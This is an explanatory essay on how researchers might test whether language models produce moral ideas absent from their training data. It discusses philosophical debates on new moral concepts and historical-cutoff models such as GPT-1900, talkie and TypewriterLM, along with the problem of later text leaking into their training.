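# Tests for moral knowledge absent from a model's training data

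## What counts as new moral knowledge for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from an enormous quantity of existing text, most of it written by people. Its moral vocabulary, examples and patterns of argument originate in that text, so a moral claim that looks original may restate something already there. Researchers have proposed several tests to distinguish new claims from restatements: training a model only on text older than a moral idea, searching the written record for an earlier statement, tracing an output to the documents that shaped it, asking experts whether they still accept a surprising conclusion after careful thought, and checking whether separately trained models arrive at the same claim. Most trials so far concern physics, mathematics or historical events, and some of the tests have been designed for morality but not yet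 run.

Suppose someone asks a model for a moral duty that people commonly overlook, and gets the following answer. A woman has driven her elderly neighbour to the clinic every Tuesday for three years. She never promised to, and she may stop whenever she likes, but she owes him notice first. If she simply fails to turn up one Tuesday, she wrongs him, even if he can afford a taxi. The answer includes a name for this wrong, "silent withdrawal", and an argument that a long-running kindness changes how the other person arranges his life, so whoever causes that change takes on some responsibility for ending the kindness gently. Neither the user nor his friends have come across this duty before. Nobody in the conversation can tell whether the model worked it out or picked it up from a sermon, advice column or forum thread in its training data. Asking the model does not help, because it has no record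 of the documents it learned from and can confidently give either answer.

### Where a model's moral language comes from

In pretraining, the first of two broad training stages, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it. Each poor prediction slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. After enough changes, the parameters hold a compressed and lossy trace of the text. The model can recite some passages word for word but not most, and those it cannot recite may still have shaped its output. A model's failure to recite a source is therefore poor evidence that the source was missing from its training data.

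Post-training covers the later stages, which shape how the model answers. Developers tune the model on sample conversations, some from paid writers and some from other models, and then reward the kinds of answer that human raters or automatic graders prefer. This adds more moral content through written principles, sample answers to dilemmas and a preference for a considerate tone. "Training data" therefore has to include all the text used in post-training, including text from other models. Otherwise, a model could learn an idea in post-training that developers had kept out of pretraining, and testers could mistake it for the model's own discovery.

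Some of a model's moral organisation seems to form early in pretraining. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect one property from a model's internal activity. Each probe corresponded to a category of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concern into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The probes found six related but distinct directions, and this arrangement appeared well before the probes reached their full accuracy. It reflected the statistics of the text. The theory's division of the foundations into two families did not show up, but with only ten possible splits to compare, the test was too weak to exclude it. These results make the training text the natural first explanation for a model's moral claims, but a particular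 claim may still have no source there, just as a chess player who learned from other people's games can find moves that nobody has played.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) proposes the hypothesis of "moral ventriloquism", which holds that alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model behave acceptably, teaches the rhetorical conventions of mature moral reasoning without the development that lies behind them in people. The argument relies on the stages psychologists use to grade moral reasoning, in which most adults are around Stage 4. If models developed moral reasoning with scale and training, their answers should vary with context, improve as models grow and settle near Stage 4, rather than cluster at the highest stages regardless of model size. This inference is incomplete, because nobody has shown that a system that learns from the finished prose of adults must go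 through the same stages as a growing child. It might reach the highest stages more directly. Still, the hypothesis is a good reason to give polished writing less weight as evidence of moral reasoning, because post-training would produce a well-written case for giving the neighbour notice whether or not any reasoning had led to that conclusion.

### Five things that can be new

Whether the driver's duty is new depends on which part of the answer one compares with earlier text.

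The wording is almost certainly new, because language allows so many combinations that most long sentences, from models or people, have never appeared before. This kind of novelty is easy to produce, and it is the only kind that string-matching software can check directly.

The verdict on the case may also be new in a thin sense, since probably nobody has ever judged a case with these exact details. A judge who applies an old statute to new facts likewise reaches a new verdict without making new law. A verdict is more interesting when people who already accepted the relevant principle had overlooked the case or had always decided it the other way. For example, people who already thought needless cruelty wrong reached such a verdict when they came to see that a customary treatment of animals was needlessly cruel.

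The model's answer looks less new when read with its argument. The model argues from reliance to responsibility, as lawyers have long done. In common-law countries, a court can sometimes hold a person to an assurance that someone else has reasonably relied on, even without a contract. Someone who had no duty to begin a rescue may still be liable for breaking it off in a way that leaves the victim worse off. The rescue case already contains most of the model's argument, with a drowning man in place of the neighbour.

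The general principle is harder to classify as new or old, because the answer depends on how one states it. "Whoever lets another person come to depend on an unpromised favour must give fair warning before withdrawing it" may have no exact predecessor, but the principle can also be stated as "Don't let people down without telling them", which is very old advice.

The remaining candidate for new moral knowledge is the concept of "silent withdrawal." The label is new, but a new concept has to sort cases in a way that existing concepts do not. If it covers the same cases as "letting someone down," it is only a new term for an existing concept. If it groups the driver with the uncle who stops writing and the friend who stops renewing an informal loan, and separates all of them from people who break promises, it may be a new concept.

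So a single answer can have new wording, a barely new verdict and an old argument, while it remains undecided whether its principle and concept are new. Similarly, a philosopher may find a new argument for the old verdict that slavery is wrong, or draw a shocking verdict from a principle that everyone accepts. Anyone who tests for novelty therefore has to choose the level beforehand. Otherwise, they can make the same output count as new by describing it very narrowly, or as old by describing it very broadly.

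### New to whom

Novelty also depends on the body of earlier thought used for comparison, and it is easy to pick one that is too small. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the considerations that 11 models raised about moral cases with those that human annotators listed. From 500 cases, the study selected the 100 where human-only considerations seemed most concentrated, a choice that favours the humans. It still counted 5,748 instances of a consideration raised only by a model and 2,542 of one raised only by a human, a ratio of 2.26. Model-only considerations outnumbered human-only ones for every model.

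This is respectable evidence that models notice considerations annotators leave out, but very weak evidence that models have new moral ideas. Annotators write down what seems relevant and stop, so a consideration missing from their list may still be commonplace. Many of the considerations raised by only one side were of familiar types. Consequences, harms and benefits accounted for 878 of those raised only by models and 917 of those raised only by humans, and the obligations of social roles accounted for 173 and 176, respectively.

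A moral idea can be new to a model's training data, to the written record or to humanity as a whole. An idea missing from the training data may still exist in an untranslated treatise or an unscanned archive. A model that reached such an idea would have rediscovered it. Scholars of the treatise would learn nothing new, but the rediscovery would be as good evidence of what models can do as an original discovery. Ideas new to the written record are rarer, and their novelty is harder to establish. Ideas new to humanity are rarer still, since people think and say a great deal that nobody writes down.

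The history of the term "sexual harassment" shows how wide that last gap can be. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), the philosopher Matthew Congdon says that a consciousness-raising group in Ithaca, New York, coined it in 1975. Members of such groups compared experiences that each had taken for a private problem. A search of everything in print up to 1974 would probably have missed much of what working women already knew and told one another. In *Making Space for Justice* (2022), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues that social movements are a regular source of moral knowledge, contributing insights that moral theory lacks, and that part of their work is "naming hitherto unnamed injustices".

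An idea new to humanity is also new to the written record and to any training data drawn from human writing. Text from other models complicates this slightly, because it could in principle contain an idea that no person has had. An idea missing from the training data or the written record is not necessarily new to humanity. A test may establish that the idea was missing from a model's data, and a thorough search can make it likely that it was missing from the record, but neither can rule out that people had already expressed it in conversation.

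### Whether moral concepts can be new at all

Some philosophers doubt that moral progress depends on new concepts. In *The Idea of Moral Progress*, Moody-Adams (1999) holds that moral beliefs progress when people more deeply grasp concepts they already have, and that moral practices progress when people build that understanding into their behaviour and institutions. She argues that a moral insight requiring a totally new concept could not spread, because other people could not assimilate it. She concludes that earlier societies failed morally because they refused to look critically at their own practices, not because they lacked ideas that had yet to be invented. Mark Hopwood's *Symposium Introduction* in Syndicate relays Congdon's summary of her position on the subordination of women, which is that concepts such as justice, equality and dignity were always available in principle, but people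 misread them or failed to act on them.

Congdon takes the other side in his book *Moral Articulation* (2024). His evidence is a list of moral terms that are about a century old or younger. The Polish jurist Raphael Lemkin coined "genocide" in 1942; Caroline Bird and Pauline Leet coined "sexism" in the 1960s, on the model of "racism"; legal scholars began to use "hate speech" in the 1980s. Congdon thinks these words partly labeled wrongs that already existed and partly changed what they described. The humiliation and the anger were real before anyone had the words, and he thinks moral thought often begins in experiences that strike people as meaningful but fit none of the terms they have. But once people have the word, they understand work, sex, law and respect differently, and this changes what a good human life can include. He therefore rejects the assumption that objective moral grounds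 cannot change over history.

Moody-Adams's argument excludes only *totally* new concepts, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. A concept can be explained in old terms and still group together things that no old term did. People could understand "sexism" from the start by analogy with "racism", and Lemkin could explain "genocide" with words everyone knew, such as "people", "destroy" and "intend". But nobody could have deduced from the concept of murder alone that preventing births within a group belongs to the same crime as shooting its members.

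Linh Mac, another contributor to the Syndicate symposium, adds a distinction that testers could use. Sometimes a person cannot find the words for a thought although the words exist, as when a philosopher struggles with a formulation and later finds that another author has put it perfectly. At other times the shared language has no adequate word, and a new concept is needed only in this second case. Mac also notes that such a gap may be partly filled. Before feminists coined "date rape" in the 1970s, the phrase "male sex aggression in dating-courtship relationships" already existed. That phrase is a clumsy precursor, meaning an earlier statement of all or most of an idea. Testers have to decide in advance whether a phrase like that counts.

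If Moody-Adams is right, testers should look in a model's verdicts and arguments for an old concept applied to a practice that nobody had examined, rather than for new moral vocabulary. On her view, the fundamental concepts will always be in the training data, so a tester who counts every old use of "justice" as a precursor will disqualify every candidate, including the great human reformers. Her view also makes failure informative, since a model trained on the text of an unjust society would have had the concepts it needed to object.

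On Congdon's view, a model starts at a disadvantage because its data consist of what people have put into words, while new moral concepts grow out of what people could not yet express. A convincing new concept from a model would therefore be more impressive, but a careful tester would also be quicker to suspect that the word was already in the data. Correctness also becomes harder to judge. Kristina Gehrman, replying to Congdon in the same symposium, uses the example of same-sex marriage. Some critics regard marriage itself as a patriarchal institution and fear that extending it extends the damage. Gehrman argues that people will learn whether these critics are right only after they have created the institution and lived in it.

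Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* challenges Moody-Adams's view that people first gain a moral insight and then put it into practice. *The dynamics of moral progress*, which takes the abolition of slavery as its example, argues that beliefs and institutions change together, driven mainly by changes in the socio-economic and epistemic conditions under which people judge. If this is correct, a model trained only on text from a slaveholding age might fail to produce a case against slavery because it lacks the conditions for the insight rather than the ability to reason towards it.

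### Why a true and new sentence is not enough

A program that fills in the sentence "Everyone who ___ owes ___ to ___" with random phrases will eventually print a real duty that no one has ever stated. Few people would say that the program has moral knowledge. A standard example from the theory of knowledge explains why. A man who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time has a true belief, but he does not know the time, because the same glance an hour later would have misled him.

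Knowledge, then, requires a way of reaching the claim that would not easily have led to a false one. In ethics, this condition has to apply to the method rather than to the claim alone. Many philosophers think that basic moral principles, if true at all, could not have been false, so asking whether a particular principle might easily have been false doesn't help. A tester can instead ask what else the same method would have produced. In the driver's case, the tester could ask the model to defend the opposite view, or repeat the question without the sympathetic details. If the model argues just as firmly that she owes her neighbour nothing whenever the phrasing leans that way, its original verdict depended on the phrasing, though it might still be right, as the clock was.

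If a user collects a thousand suggestions from a model and keeps the one that strikes him as profound, any discernment is his own. A person who takes a moral claim from a model needs to know whether the model is a reliable source, whether or not it has beliefs. This assumes only that some moral claims have better support than others and that people can be wrong about which, so it doesn't require a theory of what moral facts are.

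### Absence, production and correctness

A claim that a model has produced new moral knowledge has three parts. Absence means that the idea was not in the training data. Production means that the model reached the idea without hints in the question, supplied documents, or a person selecting it from many outputs. Correctness means that the idea is right. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. A platitude can be correct but already in the training data, a program that prints duties at random can print one that is new and correct by luck, and a model can reach an original but absurd moral idea without help.

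The tests cover these requirements very unevenly. In a temporal holdout, a model trained only on text from before a certain date is tested on ideas from after it. The main problem is leakage, the entry of later information through misdated text, editors' notes or tuning data. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to an output. Reflective endorsement is acceptance that survives informed, careful thought, including consideration of objections, and is related to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Tests based on agreement between models must account for correlated errors, the tendency of different models to make the same mistakes.

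| Test | Absence | Production | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal holdout | Strong evidence, if nothing leaks | Strong evidence, if the questions contain no hints | Only by hindsight |
| Search of the written record | A find counts against it; an empty search is weak support | None | None |
| Training-data attribution | Can turn up a source, cannot prove there was none | Some, if the estimates are sound | None |
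| Reflective endorsement by experts | Very little: experts have not read everything in the data | None | The main evidence |
| Agreement between separately trained models | None: the models may share sources | Some: makes a one-off accident less likely | Weak, because of correlated errors |

The entry "only by hindsight" means that testers using a temporal holdout must already know and accept the moral idea they are looking for. A temporal holdout is the best way to test for ideas absent from the training data, but it can only show whether a model can get from old text to a moral idea that people reached later. If nobody has reached an idea yet, there is no later text to check it against, so someone has to judge for themselves whether it is right.

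## Rediscovering physics with models trained on old text

A temporal holdout needs a model whose training data ends at a known date and an idea that people reached afterwards. Physics supplies good target ideas because historians know when Einstein published special relativity, and a physicist can check whether an answer amounts to the same theory. Moral ideas have neither a clear date nor a comparable way to check answers, so the people who build historical models have mostly tested them on physics, programming and dated events. They have run into two problems that a moral test would also face: later knowledge keeps getting into the models, and the models with little of it are weak.

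### From vintage models to the Einstein test

In a talk called *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed training models only on text from before a cutoff date, such as 2019, 1900 or AD 200. He wanted to use these vintage models to find out how well AI can forecast and invent. A tester could show a model with a 2019 cutoff the first reports of the Covid-19 pandemic and score its predictions for the following six months. A model with a 1989 cutoff could try to reinvent the web, quantum computing or behavioural economics. Evans also suggested giving a model hints towards special relativity and testing whether it can fill in the rest. This suits weak models better than asking for the whole theory, because two models that both fail to produce relativity unaided may still differ in how many hints they need.

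In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) proposed a test of superintelligence based on creative and disruptive insights, with relativity as their example. A fuller version followed in 2026. Developers first hand over the system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough, gathers what people knew before it, and lets the system learn only from that. The testers give the system the problem scientists faced at the time. While the system works on it, a human team acts as its research assistant and supplies the results of any experiment that was feasible in the period. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

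The weak point of this procedure is how testers state the problem. The proposal warns them against giving an inadvertent "guiding hand", yet one of its own examples asks the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. This is a consequence of Einstein's theory that physicists in 1904 were not trying to explain, so the question gives away part of the answer. Testers of moral ideas should expect to give similar hints by accident, since even experts who were guarding against hints included one in a short example.

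In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave the idea much wider publicity at a summit in New Delhi. He proposed it as a test of artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of human beings. *New AGI benchmark* (The News International, 2026) quotes him as saying that the system would have a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and would have to come up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. But *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes the proposal with a cutoff of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 papers as the target.

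The 1911 and 1901 cutoffs test different things. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the equivalence principle, which holds that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from steady acceleration. He thought of the principle in 1907 and included it in a review article. A model trained on German physics up to 1911 would therefore have his most original step towards general relativity in its training data, and the remaining work would be largely mathematical. A model with a 1901 cutoff would itself have to make the conceptual step towards special relativity.

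### Why a modern model will not do

Using a modern model is cheaper than training one from scratch, and modern models already read and reason better than any historical one. However, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to forget later knowledge does not reliably remove it, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only through cause and effect. A model told to write as if in early 1929 may never mention the Wall Street crash but still advise everyone to sell their shares. Researchers can also retrain a modern model on old text, as the ProgressGym project does for the morality of past centuries, but that model still starts with later ideas in its parameters.

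Another shortcut is to disguise the problem. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues remove the technical terms from landmark discoveries and present them to models as conceptual puzzles. Whether this works depends on whether the model still recognizes the discovery, and *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small test of this. A model with 20 billion parameters was given five pairs of rival accounts, three from the history of science and two made up, and had to say which account in each pair was the reinterpretation. One pair set relativity against Lorentz's theory of the aether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials with the real names, but in only 48% when every name was replaced, which is no better than guessing.

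Relativity was the exception: the model identified it every time under all conditions, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the letters stand for. Twelve repeats per pair with one model is weak evidence, but the disguise failed in the case most people want to test. Moral ideas may be no easier to disguise, since an argument about masters and slaves is still recognisable after a tester renames them A and B.

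A tester can avoid the problem of recognition by inventing a physics that nobody has written about. In one set of trials, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to infer the laws of an unfamiliar world, formulate them, make predictions and review their own work. One world replaced Newton's law of motion with F = mv, which made force proportional to velocity rather than acceleration. Another followed Aristotle's mechanics, and a third, Decay World, changed the physics in four areas at once. The models passed 6 of 15 trials in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in Decay World. In Decay World they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often calculated the wrong amount because they reverted to ordinary physics. In all three worlds, when the models reviewed an answer that contained an error, they reported no error at least two-thirds of the time.

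Tests set in invented worlds come much closer than old books do to guaranteeing that the answer is absent from the training data, and they let testers use the strongest models available. The guarantee is imperfect, since a made-up rule such as F = mv resembles the usual textbook summary of Aristotle. Testers also tell the model that ordinary physics is suspended, whereas Einstein had to notice for himself that something was wrong with premises that everyone around him accepted and that worked extremely well. These tests have no good moral counterpart, because a tester cannot stipulate that cruelty is right in an invented world and then credit the model with moral knowledge for agreeing.

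### GPT-1900 and the trouble with hints

Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, to predict text written before 1900. He used about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), after filtering out later material, and then tuned the model to answer questions. He gave it problems of the kind that led to modern physics, and a modern language model judged the answers. Before tuning, GPT-1900 favoured classical concepts. Some later answers came closer to the modern theories, but Hla thinks these successes are most likely just plausible wording.

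He is probably right, mainly because the prompts listed the assumptions to doubt. For example, a prompt might describe how physicists failed to detect the Earth's motion through the aether and then invite the model to question the aether and absolute time. Much of the difficulty in 1905 lay in working out which of many reasonable assumptions was false. If the prompt names only two, a model can reject both and seem revolutionary without having any reason to reject them. A simple control would be to add some sound assumptions to the list, such as the conservation of energy, and count how often the model rejects those too.

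Tuning can also supply hints. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, point out that GPT-1900 was tuned on answers that modern models had written freely. Even if these answers never mention relativity, a model will learn to give up basic assumptions when it meets an odd result if enough of them do so. Its boldness in physics will then come more from the modern answers than from the old text.

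Finally, the judge already knows the later physics and may read it into a vague answer. The statement that light comes in particles will look like quantum theory to such a judge, but Newton also thought that light consisted of particles, and a model trained on old books could easily have picked up the idea from him or his followers. To tell the two apart, the judge would have to ask for something that Newton's theory does not supply, such as the relation between the energy of a particle of light and its colour.

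In an independent test, Luo and colleagues gave GPT-1900 the harder part of ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science. It scored 23.9%, while guessing among four options gives about 25%. The questions are in modern English, which puts a model trained on Victorian text at a disadvantage, but it is hard to believe that a model at this level reasoned its way to relativity.

### A larger model and its modern twin

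Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a historical model four times as large. Their talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The cutoff is the end of 1930 because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States. Both of Einstein's theories were published before then, so the model can't be used to test whether they could be rediscovered. Levine and colleagues suggest other targets for future trials, including Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent.

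The most useful part of Levine and colleagues' design is a modern twin, which has the same architecture as talkie and used the same amount of computation but learned from FineWeb, a large collection of modern web pages. The twin did better on average in standard tests. The gap roughly halved when they removed questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. They suspect that badly scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain the remaining gap.

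Any serious holdout trial should have a twin like this. The historical model's failure to produce a target idea is useful evidence about discovery only if the twin, which has read about the idea many times, can explain it well. If the twin can't, models of that size probably can't handle the idea at all.

So far, Levine and colleagues have used such pairs to test programming. They showed historical and modern models of different sizes a few example Python programs and asked them to write new ones. Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so the historical models had to learn Python from the examples. They solved far fewer problems than the modern models but improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. The best one decodes a simple cipher. The model had seen the encoding program, which shifts every letter forward by five places, and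 it wrote the decoding program by changing one plus sign to a minus. As Levine and colleagues say, this suggests that the model understood something about inverse functions.

The achievement is small but real, and the scoring was generous. A problem counted as solved if the model got it right at least once in 100 attempts. This is reasonable for programs, because a computer can run all 100 and find the one that works. Moral claims can't be checked this way, so if a model produced a good one among 100, much of the credit would go to the person who picked it out.

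Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, in summer 2026, but it does not seem to have come out on time. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest historical models, and Levine and colleagues still presented the same model on their project page. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Wilkowski (2026), in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, was less hopeful that October, and wrote that researchers still have no ready-to-use historical text on the scale that really large models require. Evans had estimated that a modern model needs perhaps 50 trillion words. Scanning and better transcription will help, but the amount of text written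 in the nineteenth century is fixed.

### Measuring what a model knows about its future

An early version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, clearly contained information about Franklin D. Roosevelt's presidency and the laws of the New Deal, which came after its cutoff. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had screened the training text for anachronisms, but their filter missed some.

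One way to look for such leaks is to measure how much later events surprise the model. If the model gives the n tokens in a description of an event the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the tokens before it, and the description takes up B bytes of storage, its surprise in bits per byte is

BPB = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / (B × ln 2)

The sum in brackets becomes more negative as the text becomes less likely, so a higher score means more surprise. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits. Dividing by B makes scores comparable between long and short descriptions, and between models that split text into tokens differently. One byte is roughly one letter of English. A 100-byte description has a total surprise of 120 bits if it scores 1.2 and 130 bits if it scores 1.3. The ten extra bits mean that the model assigns the text a probability about a thousand times lower, so small differences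 in score matter.

Levine and colleagues applied the measure to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Talkie's surprise rose for events after its cutoff, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues did the same with 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines, dated between 1700 and 2025. Surprise in the historical models began to rise around their cutoffs and stayed higher afterwards. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stayed flat apart from a slight fall for recent events.

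This is the pattern we would expect if the cutoffs mostly held. The averages cannot show more than that, partly because surprise measures unfamiliar language as well as ignorance of events. A sentence about a television broadcast from space would score as surprising for a model with a 1913 cutoff even if the model contained the information that the broadcast had happened. An average over thousands of events also hides a handful of leaks, and a single leak would spoil a holdout test if it contained the target idea.

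Luo and colleagues therefore added a more direct test. For each event, they asked the model whether it knew about it, what it was and when it happened. They left out descriptions that contained a year and kept the 1,744 remaining questions that a modern model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, answered correctly. Gemini then graded the historical models' answers. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed standard did not require the year.

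Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff, and was trained on 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They compared it with talkie, GPT-1900 and two smaller models trained on nineteenth-century text, Mr. Chatterbox and TimeCapsuleLLM. The table gives the share of events each model recalled, using the tuned version where one exists.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
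|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The columns for later events are less reassuring when compared with the columns for earlier events. TimeCapsuleLLM shows no leakage because it can answer almost nothing. TypewriterLM meets the strict standard for about one in sixteen of the earlier events, many of which its books must have covered, so it would presumably also fail to recall most of whatever had leaked. Relative to what each model can recall at all, TypewriterLM leaks more than talkie under the relaxed standard, at about 3% against just under 2%, but this comparison should not count for much because it rests on roughly seven events for one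 model and nine for the other.

Talkie's score of zero under the strict standard is more troubling, because Levine and colleagues had already found that it knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its knowledge was apparently too patchy, or too dependent on how a question was worded, for the test to detect. A model can evidently pass a leakage test of more than a thousand questions about later events and still know important things about the years after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues add that values from after 1913 may have leaked into TypewriterLM undetected by their test. A value has no date for the model to get right, so finding such a leak would require eliciting particular answers and judging each one.

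### How later text gets in

Together, Evans, Levine and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues identify most of the known ways later information gets into a historical model. Some of the remedies below are already in use, and others are planned or suggested.

| Route | How it happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dates | A library may list every volume of a journal under the year the journal began | Date each volume separately, and screen the text itself for anachronisms |
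| Additions to old books | Later editors write introductions and footnotes | Remove editorial matter, and screen whole documents |
| Traces of storage and scanning | A model of London texts from 1800 to 1875 produces the phrase "Digitized by Google" | Delete stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses |
| Text recognition | Recent AI-based software inserts modern facts when it reads a scanned page | Use older software, or build a reader from old text alone |
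| Vocabulary | A list of tokens built from modern text contains modern words | Build the list from the historical collection |
| Artificial text | A modern model paraphrases old documents to make more training data | Have a clean historical model write the paraphrases |
| Tuning | Modern models write sample answers or judge the model's replies | Take answers from old books, and use historical models as judges |
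| Questions and grading | Prompts contain hints, and judges recognise what they hope to find | Fix the prompts in advance, add false leads, and grade against detailed criteria |
| Survival | People preserve the texts that later seemed important | No full remedy; a broader collection helps |

The leaks that Luo and colleagues could trace came from wrongly dated texts. TypewriterLM's answers included the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the researchers traced both to late volumes of series that had begun before 1913. So a model meant to represent the world before the First World War had been trained on text about one of the main legal achievements of the civil rights movement. This would hardly matter for a physics test, but it could decide the result of a test on racial equality.

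Several remedies also make the model worse. When Levine and colleagues trained models on text from conventional text-recognition software, the models reached only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. AI-based software reads old pages more accurately, but Levine and colleagues avoid it because it makes up facts, and they are building their own text-recognition software.

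Modern influence is hardest to keep out during tuning, since there are no chat transcripts from 1913 to learn from. Levine and colleagues began with old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, whose regular structure makes it easy to turn entries into questions and answers. They then had the modern model Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's replies, and trained talkie towards the ones it preferred. The average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. A final round used conversations between talkie and another modern Claude model. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that using modern models this way inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and report that after tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in numbered lists like those in web articles. That habit was easy to notice, but if the judge had also favoured answers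 that were kind to servants, no one reading talkie's replies could have told whether the kindness came from the manuals or from the judge.

Luo and colleagues set stricter rules for their tuning data. Each answer comes from a passage written before 1913 and may contain only words and numbers from that passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Software discards answers that break this rule, with some allowance for word endings and scanning errors. They used 1,000 of these answers, with questions written by a modern model and checked by people, to teach TypewriterLM to write suitable questions itself. It then produced many more, and a modern judge filtered the results down to 287,860 pairs. The restriction hurt performance surprisingly little. One version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons on 376 prompts against GPT-1900, whose tuning had no such limits.

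The rule keeps out modern words, but some modern ideas can still get through because old words can express them. Every word in "a wife may refuse her husband" was in common use in 1800, though many readers then would have denied the claim. A passage containing those words could pass the check with the new meaning. The modern judge also decided which answers were good enough to keep. Still, this is the most careful attempt so far to stop tuning from reintroducing modern ideas that the cutoff excluded, and the remaining modern influence is probably much smaller than in talkie or GPT-1900.

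### Whether a language model could make the jump

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models are the wrong kind of system for the task. If he is right, cleaner and larger models would not help. He starts from a sketch in one of Einstein's letters. In the sketch, a scientist jumps from sense experience to a set of axioms, then deduces consequences to test against experience. Zahavy thinks current language models can do the deduction but cannot make the jump.

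He argues by elimination. Induction, which finds general patterns in data, could not have produced general relativity because Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly. Experimenters had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate. Mercury's orbit differed slightly from the theory's prediction, but astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and might well have posited Vulcan too. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it works out what follows from axioms, and Einstein lacked the axioms he needed. This leaves abduction, the invention of a hypothesis to explain something puzzling.

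The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy distinguishes two forms of abduction. Language models can do the ordinary form, which a doctor uses to match symptoms to a known disease. The harder form requires inventing an explanation for which no words exist yet. Einstein did this by imagining what a person would feel while falling from a roof, or inside a box accelerating through space. Zahavy concludes that an AI would need something similar, and suggests simulated worlds in which it can act and observe the results.

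Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and might even find the mistake that delayed Einstein for two years. He also concedes that it could plausibly notice that Maxwell's theory of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. This last concession weakens the argument about errors. A system that predicts the motions of the planets with almost no error may still have a contradiction to resolve, and by Zahavy's own account, a conceptual conflict of this kind started Einstein off. Although the lack of an error explains why relativity would not appear as a by-product of training on astronomical data, it doesn't explain why a trained model could not think of the equivalence principle while trying to remove the contradiction.

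The argument from bodily experience has a similar gap. Einstein's recollections are good evidence of how he reached the principle, but there may be other ways to reach it. People have written for centuries about falling, ships and carriages, and the moment when a lift begins to move. An experiment could test whether a reader who has never fallen can reach the principle from these descriptions, but Zahavy's paper doesn't report one.

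A historical model would be suitable for that experiment, but the present ones are too small to settle the matter. GPT-1900 had some partial successes, but its prompts contained hints, so these do not refute Zahavy. It also does no better than chance on difficult school science, so it would fail whether or not language models in general can make the jump, and its failures therefore do not support him. If a stronger model succeeded without hints, that would be strong evidence against him. The model's training data would have to exclude the jump, so Hassabis's 1911 version would be the wrong test unless someone removed Einstein's papers on gravity from the data.

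Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, but he remarks in passing that strong feelings can play the part that physical intuition played for Einstein, and mentions the anger behind Marx's analysis of capital. Congdon has a similar view of where new moral concepts begin. A model trained on old text has no such feelings, but it has the letters, diaries and court testimony of people who had them and described them as well as they could. This is a fuller record than Einstein's predecessors left of what it is like to ride in an accelerating box.

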